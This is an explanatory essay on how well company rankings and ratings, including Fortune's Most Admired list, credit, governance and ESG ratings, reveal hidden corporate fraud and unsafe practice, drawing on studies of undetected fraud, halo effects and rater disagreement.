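# How well company rankings and ratings reveal hidden misconduct and poor safety

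## What company rankings and ratings measure

Company rankings and ratings are outsiders' judgements of businesses, published as a place on a list, a letter grade, a score or a certificate. Magazines, research firms, credit agencies and campaign groups produce them. Investors, customers and job-seekers use them to choose between companies they cannot inspect themselves. In artificial intelligence, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index.

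Many people take a high ranking or rating as a sign of good conduct. Whether this is justified depends on how well ratings reveal *hidden misconduct*, meaning fraud, law-breaking or unsafe practice that has already happened but is not yet public when the rater grades the company. Misconduct that is already public doesn't test a rating, because anyone can mark a company down for it.

### Who judges, and from what evidence

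A reputational ranking orders companies by what people think of them. The best known is *Fortune* magazine's World's Most Admired Companies. *Apple tops the 2026 World's Most Admired Companies list* (Heimer and DeCarlo, 2026) describes it as a "ranking of corporate reputation". According to Fortune's *Methodology for World's Most Admired Companies* (2024), the magazine and its partner, the consulting firm Korn Ferry, start with about 1,500 large companies and keep the highest-revenue ones in each industry, which left 660 that year. Korn Ferry then asks executives, directors and securities analysts to score the companies in their own industry on nine criteria, including quality of management, investment value and social responsibility. The executives work at companies in the pool, so they score their rivals and their own employers. Companies that score in the top half of their industry make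 the list.

Nobody in this process examines the companies' accounts or visits their plants, and obeying the law is not one of the nine criteria. Executives at rival companies may well hear rumours that never reach an auditor, so the survey could in principle pick up hidden problems. But *Fortune* claims only to measure reputation. On its methodology pages, it mentions no fee for being listed, though it directs anyone interested in the list's logo to a licensing partner.

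A jury or an editor usually judges awards using material that the entrants send in, sometimes with a fee. For a certificate, an auditor checks a site or a management system against a written standard, such as ISO 14001 for environmental management, and the company that wants the certificate normally pays for the audit. The auditor does see records and premises, but the certificate shows only that the company met the standard at the time of the audit, though the logo on a website may suggest more.

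A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Analysts at agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch base it on published accounts and often on confidential information from the borrower. The borrower usually pays for the rating, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The agencies do not audit the accounts, so a company that fakes its profits can mislead them.

Governance ratings score how well a company arranges its board, executive pay, audit and shareholder rights. They spread after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, compared four of them, and the methods had little in common:

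- Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) combined some 64 variables from public filings and company surveys, and weighted them by their past correlation with risk and performance.
- GovernanceMetrics International recorded hundreds of items as "yes", "no" or "not disclosed".
- The Corporate Library had its analysts avoid checklists and assign a grade from A to F on their own judgement.
- Audit Integrity ran a statistical model, mostly on accounting data, to look for patterns that resembled past fraud.

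Investors were ISS's main customers, but Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010) notes that companies also hired ISS to help them improve the ratings it gave them. Until 2010, a company could earn extra credit if its directors took ISS courses.

ESG ratings cover a company's environmental, social and governance record, or its exposure to risks of those kinds. MSCI, one of the largest raters, describes its ratings in *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) as an opinion of how companies manage "financially relevant" risks and opportunities. A companion document (MSCI, 2024) defines these as issues that may bring the company financial losses or benefits. By that definition, harm to workers or neighbours counts only so far as it may affect the company's own finances. The grades, which run from AAA to CCC, are also relative to industry, so an AAA for a coal company means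 only that it has done better than other coal companies. Sustainalytics, a competitor, similarly describes its ratings as measuring exposure to material risks and how well companies manage them.

MSCI's analysts rate companies using only public information. According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022), they draw on company reports, government data and more than 3,400 media sources. They send out no questionnaires and disregard anything a company tells them that is not also public. This prevents companies from influencing their grades by privately giving MSCI favourable information, and MSCI does not sell them advice on raising their grades. It also means that a secret fraud can lower the grade only indirectly, through public traces such as a weak board or a run of small fines.

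Timing adds a further limit. MSCI updates underlying scores weekly but holds the letter grade steady until an analyst reviews the company, typically once a year. A severe new controversy can bring the review forward, and in that case the downgrade follows the scandal. (MSCI planned changes to its model for the first half of 2026, as MSCI (2025) explains, so some of these details may have moved.)

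Most raters never promised to detect fraud, so it would be unfair to say they broke a promise by missing it. Some governance raters did promise to detect it, Audit Integrity most directly. Either way, someone who reads a good grade as reassurance needs to know how much the grade changes the chance that something is wrong.

### How to score a warning

One way researchers test ratings is to check how closely different raters' scores match when they judge the same quality. This is called *agreement between raters*, or convergent validity. It is usually measured by a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. MSCI's *Climate Matters* reports a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between ESG ratings from different providers, compared with 0.9 for credit ratings. Low agreement means that the raters are measuring different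 things or measuring badly. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because raters who all read the same annual report will share its errors.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score given today separates the companies that later turn out to be at fault from those that do not. This is the test that matters for hidden misconduct, and it needs four numbers:

- The *base rate* is the share of all companies that have the fault.
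- *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty companies that the rating flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of sound companies that it flags.
- The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

Events that can signal misconduct tend to be rare. Among the 6,968 US companies that Daines and colleagues studied, just over 6% restated their earnings for at least one year between 2004 and 2007, and about 3.5% faced a shareholder class action in 2006 or 2007.

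In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 60 are committing fraud. A rater gives low grades, treated here as flags, to 60% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Fraudulent | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade (flag) | 36 | 188 | 224 |
| Good grade | 24 | 752 | 776 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

This rating is clearly better than chance, since a fraudulent company is three times as likely as a sound one to get a low grade. But sound companies so outnumber fraudulent ones that 188 of the 224 companies with low grades (84%) have done nothing wrong.

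Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in one line when it is written in odds:

*odds of fraud after the flag = odds of fraud before the flag × likelihood ratio*

Before the flag, the odds are 60 to 940, or 3 to 47. The flag's likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, which is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 9 to 47 after the flag, a probability of 16%. At this base rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time.

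A good grade lowers the probability of fraud by the same reasoning. Fraudulent companies get one 40% of the time and sound companies 80% of the time, so a good grade halves the odds of fraud, and the probability falls from 6% to about 3%. The grade is informative, but it provides less reassurance than the base rate, because a company picked at random already had a 94% chance of being sound.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The rating classifies 788 of the 1,000 companies correctly, but a rater who gave every company a good grade would classify 940 correctly without detecting any fraud. Whether a 16% chance of fraud is useful depends on the reader's purpose. An investor with plenty of other shares to buy might avoid all 224 companies, but a journalist could not accuse any of them on that basis.

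### The fraud that nobody finds

The table requires knowing which 60 companies are fraudulent, but researchers see only the misconduct that came to light. They have to count every company that has kept its misconduct hidden as a sound one.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. The share of companies that commit fraud equals the share that commit it and get caught, divided by the chance that a fraud gets caught. The share caught can be observed, but the chance of getting caught has to be estimated. The paper does this using the collapse of the energy company Enron, which failed in a scandal in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. All of its clients then needed new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully. Journalists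 and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for similar scandals.

The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003, so fear of the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If so, the normal chance of detection is the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies divided by the rate among former Andersen clients.

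The estimated chance of a fraud coming to light was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected, 0.34 for accounting restatements, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the two measures of misconduct that a new auditor could best uncover, and pool them into a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

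In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later surfaced. Dividing by 0.33 gives the headline estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Dividing instead by 0.47, the detection rate for that same class of fraud, gives 7%. For accounting violations more serious than clerical errors, the estimate is 41%, though Dyck and colleagues do not consider all of these severe misreporting.

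The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, seems reasonable. They were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000. There was also no significant gap in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, although the estimate for securities fraud was still 0.63 and based on only 53 cases. The second assumption, that all fraud at former Andersen clients was exposed, is surely false, but if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than estimated. On the other hand, nervous new auditors may have forced restatements that an ordinary auditor would have let pass, which would exaggerate the hidden share. "Fraud" here also means alleged fraud, because the securities cases ended in settlements and no court established intent. The exact fraction is therefore uncertain, but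 the case that a large share of fraud goes undetected is fairly strong.

How much undetected fraud distorts a test of a rating depends on which frauds stay hidden. Suppose that in the invented example one fraud in three surfaces, whatever the company's grade. Researchers then see 20 frauds, 12 at companies with low grades and 8 at companies with good ones. They still measure a sensitivity of 60%, and the likelihood ratio falls only slightly, from 3 to about 2.8. The apparent hit rate falls much more. Only 12 of the 224 low grades, about 5%, appear to have gone to fraudulent companies, when the true figure is 16%.

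However, fraud may be detected more often at companies with low ratings. Daines and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which company directors named a low governance rating as a red flag that leads them to monitor more closely. If low grades attract scrutiny, half of the frauds at companies with low grades might surface (18 of 36), but only a quarter of those at companies with good grades (6 of 24). The measured likelihood ratio would then rise to about 3.6, making the rating seem more accurate than it is, because the rating influenced where people looked.

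The bias can also run the other way and make a useful rating look nearly worthless. Daines and colleagues point out that a restatement requires a minimal level of governance, because someone must be able to notice that the accounts are wrong. The worst-run companies may never notice. If only 6 of the 36 frauds at companies with low grades are discovered, against 12 of the 24 at companies with good grades, the measured likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, half its true value.

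Company size can also make a rater look better or worse at spotting misconduct than it is. For securities fraud, Dyck and colleagues estimate a detection rate of 0.47 at large companies and 0.29 at smaller ones, where lawyers stand to earn less from a lawsuit. A rater that favours large companies will therefore seem to miss more fraud than an equally good rater that favours small ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar size. It is harder to correct for scrutiny that the rating itself provoked, because directors and investors have already seen the rating by the time anyone tests it.

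## Why a rating can follow reputation instead of conduct

A rater who cannot see hidden misconduct still has to score the company, and will base the score on visible things such as profits, published policies, press coverage and other people's grades. These also make up much of the company's reputation. A rating can therefore measure how good a company looks, even if everyone involved is honest. This can happen in several ways, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

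### How reputation gets into the score

The **halo effect** is the tendency to judge particular qualities from a general impression. *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) described a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. Thorndike concluded that the assessors tended to "think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this influence each separate judgement.

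A high correlation between scores is not enough to show a halo effect, because some good qualities really do go together. A well-managed company, for example, may also make better products. But real qualities correlate to different degrees, so if every pair of scores correlates about equally, raters probably based them all on a single impression. For companies, that impression often comes from financial success. A halo effect would therefore make social responsibility scores rise and fall with profits, even when the company treats its workers and neighbours no differently. *Fortune*'s survey is vulnerable to this effect because the same executives score all nine criteria.

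A rater who relies on a company's disclosures can easily confirm that it has an anti-bribery policy, but not that its salespeople pay no bribes. Sometimes the rater isn't required to check. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) point out in *The Credit Ratings Game* that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit agencies had no duty to verify the home loans behind the securities they rated. When one agency reviewed 45 loan files, it reported "the appearance of fraud or misrepresentations in almost every file".

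If a rating depends on disclosure, scores should rise with the number and length of a company's published policies. Large companies, which can afford reporting staff, should outscore small ones that behave equally well. A new policy should raise the score even if fines, injuries or restatements don't fall afterward. Raters who inspect sites should also disagree with raters who read reports.

Bolton and colleagues model a rating agency that has private but imperfect information about whether an investment is good or bad. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, the company selling the investment. If the issuer pays, the agency publishes the rating. If the issuer refuses, investors never see it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others account for the agency's incentives. An agency that overrates a bad investment earns its fee now but may lose future business if the investment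 fails.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, or when it expects to lose less if caught. They argue that both conditions are more common in booms. More precise information has mixed effects, because it increases the profit from inflating a rating but also the chance of getting caught.

Ratings can also be too high when every rater is honest, if companies choose which ratings to publish. Suppose two raters make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the company publishes the higher score. The published score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, or about 8.5 points with three raters. If the company becomes harder to assess and the errors double, the bias doubles too. This is why Skreta and Veldkamp identify the growing complexity of assets as the trigger for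 ratings inflation before the crisis. Competition between raters may increase the bias, because it gives companies more scores to choose from.

This mechanism mainly applies to credit ratings, certificates and awards with an entry fee. If it is at work, ratings a company buys should be higher than ratings it did not ask for, with no better outcomes to justify them, and the gap should widen in good times. Companies with missing ratings should also be worse than average. Inflating every score equally would not change the ranking, but bad companies have more to gain from an inflated score, which makes the ranking less accurate.

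Companies that know which items count toward a rating can game it by improving only those items. Credit agencies have sold issuers advice on what rating to expect, which Bolton and colleagues compare to a teacher giving out exam questions in advance. If companies are gaming a rating, the listed items should improve soon after the rater publishes its method, starting with the cheapest to improve, and companies should cluster just above the cut-offs. Unlisted items should not change. The rating's predictive validity should then decline as more investors rely on it, because companies gain more by gaming it.

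Credit ratings may be slow to change because reversals are expensive for investors. Investors often require fund managers to sell any bond that falls below a certain grade. If the agency soon reverses a downgrade, the manager has paid to sell the bond and must pay again to buy it back. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, say that users of credit ratings have consistently preferred stable ones because of these trading costs.

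In *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, Cantor and Mann (2006) measured how much accuracy their own agency, Moody's, loses through this stability. They compared its ratings with ratings derived from share prices and company debts for 2,820 issuers between 1999 and 2005, 299 of which defaulted. The accuracy ratio measures how well a rating ranks borrowers that later default below the rest, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

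| | One-year accuracy ratio | Ratings unchanged over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's ratings | just over 80% | just over 78% |
| Share-price-based ratings | 84.6% | 13.7% |

Cantor and Mann then let the share-price-based ratings change only when they were at least five steps out of date on a 21-step scale. This made them about as stable as Moody's ratings and slightly less accurate than Moody's. Moody's lower accuracy compared with the original share-price-based ratings therefore seems to come from holding ratings steady rather than from poor analysis. The comparison concerns default, however, and a rater might be even slower to respond to misconduct, which share prices may not reflect until it is public.

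A rating that changes slowly reflects the company's past record, which is also the basis of its reputation. If ratings are slow, downgrades should come after bad press and falls in the share price, often as a series of small steps in the same direction. Slow ratings should also compare better with market measures over long periods than over short ones, and Cantor and Mann report that this is true of Moody's ratings.

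Wells (1907), in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, took agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy only "in the absence of constant error", meaning an error that pushes every judge the same way. Raters who copy each other's grades or rely on the same documents will share such an error.

If *k* raters have equally large errors and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of their scores has an error variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* times that of a single rater. With *r* = 0.5, ten raters provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more raters can never provide more information than two independent ones would.

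If raters rely on the same evidence, they should miss problems at the same companies, and combining their scores should barely improve prediction. The timing of score changes can help distinguish shared evidence from copying. Raters who share evidence will change their scores soon after the same news, while raters who copy will change theirs after a prominent rater does, even without news.

### A small model of the score

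A simple equation shows how much these mechanisms can matter:

*S = a·C + b·R + error*

Here *S* is the score, *C* is the company's conduct and *R* is its visible reputation. Conduct and reputation each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ (rho). The weights *a* and *b* show how strongly the score depends on conduct and reputation, respectively, and the error is unrelated to both. The halo effect increases *b*. Gaming lowers *a* because the measured items lose their connection with conduct.

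The correlation between the score and conduct is then:

*(a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ + error variance)*

The top line shows that conduct affects the score directly through *a* and indirectly through *bρ*, because reputation carries some information about conduct. The bottom line is the standard deviation of the score.

The table assumes a rater who relies mostly on reputation, with illustrative values of *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8 and an error variance of 0.3. The last column shows how closely two such raters would agree if their errors were independent.

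| Correlation of reputation with conduct (ρ) | Correlation of score with conduct | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The raters agree about equally in every row, even though their scores range from useless to fairly informative. Their agreement comes almost entirely from reputation, which they can all see. Adding more raters doesn't help much. When ρ is 0, averaging an unlimited number of them would raise the correlation with conduct only from 0.20 to 0.24, because averaging removes the random errors but leaves the weight on reputation unchanged.

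A rater who relies on reputation can still judge conduct well if companies with better reputations also tend to behave better. If the correlation between reputation and conduct, ρ, is negative, reputation misleads the rater, and with these weights a ρ below −0.25 would make a good score a warning sign. For hidden misconduct, the relevant ρ is the correlation between reputation and conduct that is *not yet public*. It is probably lower than the correlation with conduct as a whole, because known scandals have already damaged the reputations of the companies involved.

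### Reputation as a bond for good conduct

Economists have a strong argument that ρ should be positive. A good name is valuable and a company can lose it by misbehaving, so companies with better names have more reason to behave. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, developed this argument for companies whose customers cannot judge quality before buying. They assume that managers care only about wealth, not honesty, and that no court will enforce a promise of quality.

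A company can sell poor goods at the price of good ones and make a large profit once. All its customers then find out and leave. If it stays honest, it earns a smaller profit every year. Let *H* be the honest company's yearly profit, beyond what its resources could earn elsewhere, and *K* the one-off profit from cheating. At interest rate *i*, the honest profits are worth *H/i* today and the cheating profit is worth *K/(1 + i)*. Honesty pays when:

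*K/H < (1 + i)/i*

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the yearly honest profit. But in a perfectly competitive market, *H* is zero, so cheating is always profitable. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers can count on quality only if they pay a premium over the competitive price. Competition then drives companies to spend the value of that premium on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, signs and logos. A company that cheats forfeits this spending, like a deposit.

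If this is right, a rating that detects no misconduct and only records which companies have the most valuable names would still be useful, because it would identify those with the most to lose. A good rating may even improve conduct, because a company that can use it to charge more has more to lose from exposure. Klein and Leffler make a similar point about price in reply to the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who warned in 1945 that once buyers judge quality by price, sellers can use price to manipulate them. They argue that a high price also changes the seller's own incentives.

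The argument that reputation deters misconduct is weakest where misconduct stays hidden, because it assumes that every customer learns of the cheating by the next purchase. If only one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for large US companies, then, leaving aside fines and prison, a good name has to be worth three times the gain from fraud to deter it. Reputation also gives companies a reason to conceal misconduct, because the company with the best name has the most to lose by admitting that an employee broke the law. Highly regarded companies might therefore commit less misconduct but hide a larger share of it.

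The deterrent also depends on the company expecting future sales. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last period. Because buyers foresee this, the premium also fails in the period before, and so on back to the first. The same may be true of an executive who plans to leave next year with a bonus, since most of the damage from a later scandal will fall on others. The argument also barely covers harm to people who are not customers, since buyers may stay with a company that pollutes a distant river.

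### The pressure that comes with a good name

Success also raises expectations, and a company may cheat to meet them. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, attribute this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Investors come to expect growth that no company can sustain, and managers see a return to ordinary results as a loss. The second explanation is hubris, as managers with a long run of success may come to believe they cannot fail. Among large US manufacturers, Mishina and colleagues found that performance above expectations made illegal activity more likely, especially at prominent companies.

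This argument applies even if the company deserves its reputation. According to the Mendoza School of Business's summary of the research, prominence can result from high ethical standards and still create new pressure. A rating could then be correct when the rater gives it but become less reliable later, partly because the high grade itself raised expectations.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

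Counting scandals can't show whether highly regarded companies behave better or worse than others, because famous companies attract more attention. Mishina and colleagues counted convictions and settlements, according to 3BL Media's *Quarterly Pressures Turn Good Execs Bad*, so prosecutors' greater interest in prominent companies could explain part of their result. A fair test needs equal scrutiny, which could come from random inspections or from an event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which sent new auditors into many companies at once. These checks should find fewer faults at highly regarded companies if the fear of losing a good reputation deters misconduct more than the pressure to perform encourages it, and more faults if the pressure is stronger.

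The timing of misconduct can also help distinguish the two accounts, though both predict trouble when prospects worsen. Innovations Report's *When good companies do bad things* says that the prospect of poor future performance, rather than poor past performance, drives companies to break the law. That fits the pressure account, but a bleak future also reduces the value of a good name, so it fits the bond account too. The accounts differ on a thriving company that is about to miss a target by a small margin. Pressure should tempt it to cheat, but the bond should keep it honest because it still has a valuable future to protect.

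Researchers could also study what happens when exposure becomes more likely, for example after a new law to protect whistleblowers. If reputation acts as a bond, misconduct should fall most at companies with the best reputations, since they have the most to lose. Executives who believe they cannot fail should respond less. Researchers would also need to check whether exposed companies lose customers and profits for long, because without that loss there is no bond.

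The link between reputation and conduct may depend on the type of misconduct. It should be strongest for product quality, because customers notice faulty products and can go elsewhere. Investors, however, put pressure most directly on reported earnings. A good reputation could therefore be a good sign for product quality and a bad one for the accounts, and a single overall rating would hide the difference.

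## Whether raters agree and what their scores contain

### The financial halo in the *Fortune* survey

Several studies have tested *Fortune*'s survey for a halo effect by checking whether scores for separate qualities rise and fall together and whether scores follow profits.

In 1994, Fryxell and Wang applied factor analysis to the eight criteria the survey then used. This method finds the smallest number of underlying quantities that could produce the correlations in a set of scores. If respondents had judged innovation, product quality and social responsibility separately, the analysis should have needed several factors. According to *Managerial Cognition and Reputation* (Tracey, Kabanoff and Newton, 2011), Fryxell and Wang suggested that the criteria "imply a model where all items load on a single factor", which largely represents financial performance. *Preliminary Evidence on the Structure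 and Determinants of Global Corporate Reputations* reports that *Fortune*'s 1997 global survey produced very similar correlations and factor loadings.

The survey's design accounts for some of this. Tracey and colleagues point out that the most numerous and specific criteria are financial, such as long-term investment value and financial soundness. A fairer test is the score for responsibility to the community and the environment, which has no obvious link to profits. *An Investigation of Real Versus Perceived CSP in S&P-500 Firms* (Liston-Heyes and Ceton, 2009) cites studies in which financial performance explained up to 44% of the variation in that score. McGuire and colleagues found that the score was more closely related to a company's earlier financial performance than to its later performance. That makes it less likely that respondents were recognizing responsible conduct that later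 improved financial performance.

In *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies*, Brown and Perry (1994) estimated that past financial results explained 55% of the variance in the overall ratings in the 1991 survey. To remove this halo, they proposed subtracting the score that a company's finances predict from its actual score, which would leave 45% of the original variance. A company that scores 6 when its finances predict 7 ends up at −1, below a company that scores 5 when its finances predict 4, which ends up at +1.

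The remaining score is an imperfect measure of conduct because it may reflect fame, industry fashions and chance as well as what executives know about their rivals. The subtraction can also remove too much, because part of the link with profits may be accurate, and a correlation cannot separate that part from the halo.

*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes experiments in which the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. This shows that news of success alone can create a halo, but because these people were judging their own groups, it doesn't show how large the halo is in *Fortune*'s survey. A company that fakes its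 profits may get the halo too, so accounting fraud could raise its score for social responsibility.

The halo may have weakened since 1991. *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance* (Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer, 2011) found a far weaker link between financial performance and overall ratings in more recent surveys. Tracey and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Roberts and Dowling, in which earlier financial performance explained only about 15% of the variance in relative reputation.

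The financial results that impress respondents may also have changed. *Under Construction*, by Bermiss, Zajac and King, studied several decades of the rankings and found that respondents relied heavily on traditional measures such as revenue and net income, but also on newer ones as these came into fashion. During the dot-com boom, for example, many young companies climbed the rankings despite low net income. A study that measured success only by net income would mistake this newer halo for independent judgement. Social performance has recently begun to affect the rankings too, but less.

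Liston-Heyes and Ceton compared *Fortune*'s social responsibility score with ratings from KLD, a research firm that recorded 54 yes-or-no items about each company from media sources. Across 242 large US companies in 2002, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.14, which means they put a random pair of companies in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company's two ranks differed by 69 places on average, compared with about 81 for two unrelated rankings. The appliance maker Whirlpool ranked 44th on KLD's data and 241st in *Fortune*'s survey.

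Larger and more profitable companies tended to rank higher in *Fortune* than in KLD. Each extra percentage point of return on assets went with a gain of nearly three places in the *Fortune* ranking relative to KLD's. Liston-Heyes and Ceton treat KLD as the measure of actual conduct, which they admit is a very strong assumption. But the press covers large companies more closely, so KLD may have recorded more of their faults. Press coverage explains the profitability gap less well, and a halo effect seems the likelier cause there.

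### Four governance ratings

The *Fortune* survey is an opinion poll, so a halo in it is unsurprising. Commercial governance ratings follow stated methods and use far more data, but the four that Daines and colleagues compared for 2005 mostly showed little agreement. ISS and GovernanceMetrics scores had a correlation of 0.48. The correlations for the other five pairs were between −0.01 and 0.08, so an investor who knew one rating in a pair could predict almost nothing about the other.

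Random error can't explain this. Audit Integrity's scores for 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of 0.56, and ISS's had one of 0.85. If these two raters had measured the same quality, and differed only through random errors that changed every year, their scores would have had a correlation of about 0.69 with each other. Both were measuring something fairly steady, but apparently not the same thing. (Steady does not mean correct, since a rater can repeat the same mistake every year.)

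Daines and colleagues tested how well more than 90 governance variables explained each rater's scores. The variables explained 49% of the variation in ISS's ratings, 41% in GovernanceMetrics', 22% in The Corporate Library's and 5% in Audit Integrity's. ISS and GovernanceMetrics, the two raters that agreed, were therefore the two whose ratings depended most on formal arrangements that anyone can count.

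The Corporate Library also produced a "best practices" checklist score, which it left out of its main rating. The main rating was almost unrelated to the ratings from ISS and GovernanceMetrics, but the checklist score had correlations of 0.45 and 0.32 with them. Daines and colleagues attribute this agreement to shared inputs, so it is weak evidence that those inputs matter.

Low agreement limits how good the ratings can be. If three sets of scores are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with anything else cannot add up to more than 1. This applies to The Corporate Library, Audit Integrity and either one of the other two, whose correlations with each other were close to zero. If all three measured "good governance" equally well, none could have a correlation with it above about 0.6. If one reached 0.9, the other two could reach only about 0.3 each. The scores' small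 positive correlations relax these limits a little. At most one of the three could be an excellent measure of governance, and the correlations don't show which one, if any. None of the four ratings predicted trouble well enough to support its maker's claims, as the next section explains.

### Where ESG ratings part ways

ESG ratings agree with each other more than these governance ratings do, but not closely. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A 2019 version of the paper, with five raters, found an average of 0.61.

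The study also traces where the disagreement comes from. Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' many indicators into one common set of categories, so that they could compare like with like, and then split the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* is which categories a rater includes. One may count political lobbying, for example, and another may ignore it.
- *Measurement* is how a rater scores a category. Two raters may both cover workplace safety, but one counts injuries and the other checks for a safety policy.
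- *Weight* is how much each category contributes to the final grade.

An invented example shows how all three can contribute to one gap. Rater A gives a company 80 for safety and 60 for pollution, for an average of 70. Rater B gives it 40 for safety, 60 for pollution and 20 for lobbying. Lobbying counts for half of B's total and the others for a quarter each, which makes 35. The table shows the change from A's method to B's one step at a time.

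| Change to A's method | Company's score | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | |
| Use B's safety score | 50 | Measurement: 20 points |
| Add lobbying, with equal weights | 40 | Scope: 10 points |
| Use B's weights | 35 | Weight: 5 points |

(A different order of steps would divide the 35 points somewhat differently.)

In the real ratings, Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. An investor who reweighted every rater's categories to suit their own values would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

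They also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores for specific categories. Thorndike noticed this pattern in 1915, and it appears even in rating firms with long lists of indicators and formal procedures. The financial halo in the *Fortune* survey can bring scores closer together, if all raters admire the same profitable companies. But the rater effect moves scores apart if each rater forms its own impression of a company, because a single difference of opinion is repeated across many categories.

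Raters can also disagree because some learn of bad news later than others. *The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* (2025), a study of Chinese raters, cites work by Lin and Cui that names this delay as one cause of disagreement in China. Two raters with identical methods could give different grades for a few months after a scandal. Before the scandal becomes public, this delay can't make them disagree, but their ratings may be no more accurate.

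### "We measure different things"

Raters can reply that they disagree on purpose because their ratings measure different things. An investor who worries about the climate needs a different rating from one who worries about labour rights.

The reply is fair for some of the disagreement. Audit Integrity mainly looked for signs of false accounting, so there was no reason for its scores to match those of a rater that studied takeover defences. Differences in scope and weight, which together account for 44% of the divergence in ESG ratings, may also reflect honest disagreement about what matters.

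Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016) tested whether six well-established raters of social responsibility disagree only because they define it differently. The raters still disagreed even after the study adjusted for explicit differences in their definitions, and Chatterji and colleagues concluded that the ratings have low validity. Berg and colleagues' results support this conclusion, because they attribute a large share of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that raters score the same category of the same company differently.

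Counting injuries and checking safety policies may both be legitimate ways to rate safety, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the grade can't tell which one it reflects. Governance raters can't easily attribute their near-zero agreement to different aims, because they claimed to warn of the same disasters. Daines and colleagues quote ISS as having "no doubt" that its ratings could have helped some investment managers avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom, and The Corporate Library as claiming that it had identified both boards as likely to run into problems.

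The 2025 study of Chinese raters cites a 2015 paper by Semenova and Hassel, in which different raters' overall environmental scores did not converge, but their scores for specific environmental dimensions were highly correlated. Raters may therefore agree on a well-defined question but disagree once they combine the answers into a total. The case against ESG ratings is strongest for the overall grade, the score most people see.

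Even if the raters are entirely right that they each measure something different, that doesn't help someone who takes a good grade as a sign of good conduct in general, because no single grade covers all of it.

### Why credit ratings agree, and what agreement is worth

MSCI puts the correlation between different agencies' credit ratings at about 0.9. Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, says the main difference is that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. Everyone can see whether a borrower repays or defaults, so credit agencies can check old ratings against defaults and correct their methods, which pushes them towards similar ratings. ESG raters have no comparable event to show that a grade was wrong, and misconduct that stays hidden never enters the record. Berg therefore expects ESG ratings to keep diverging.

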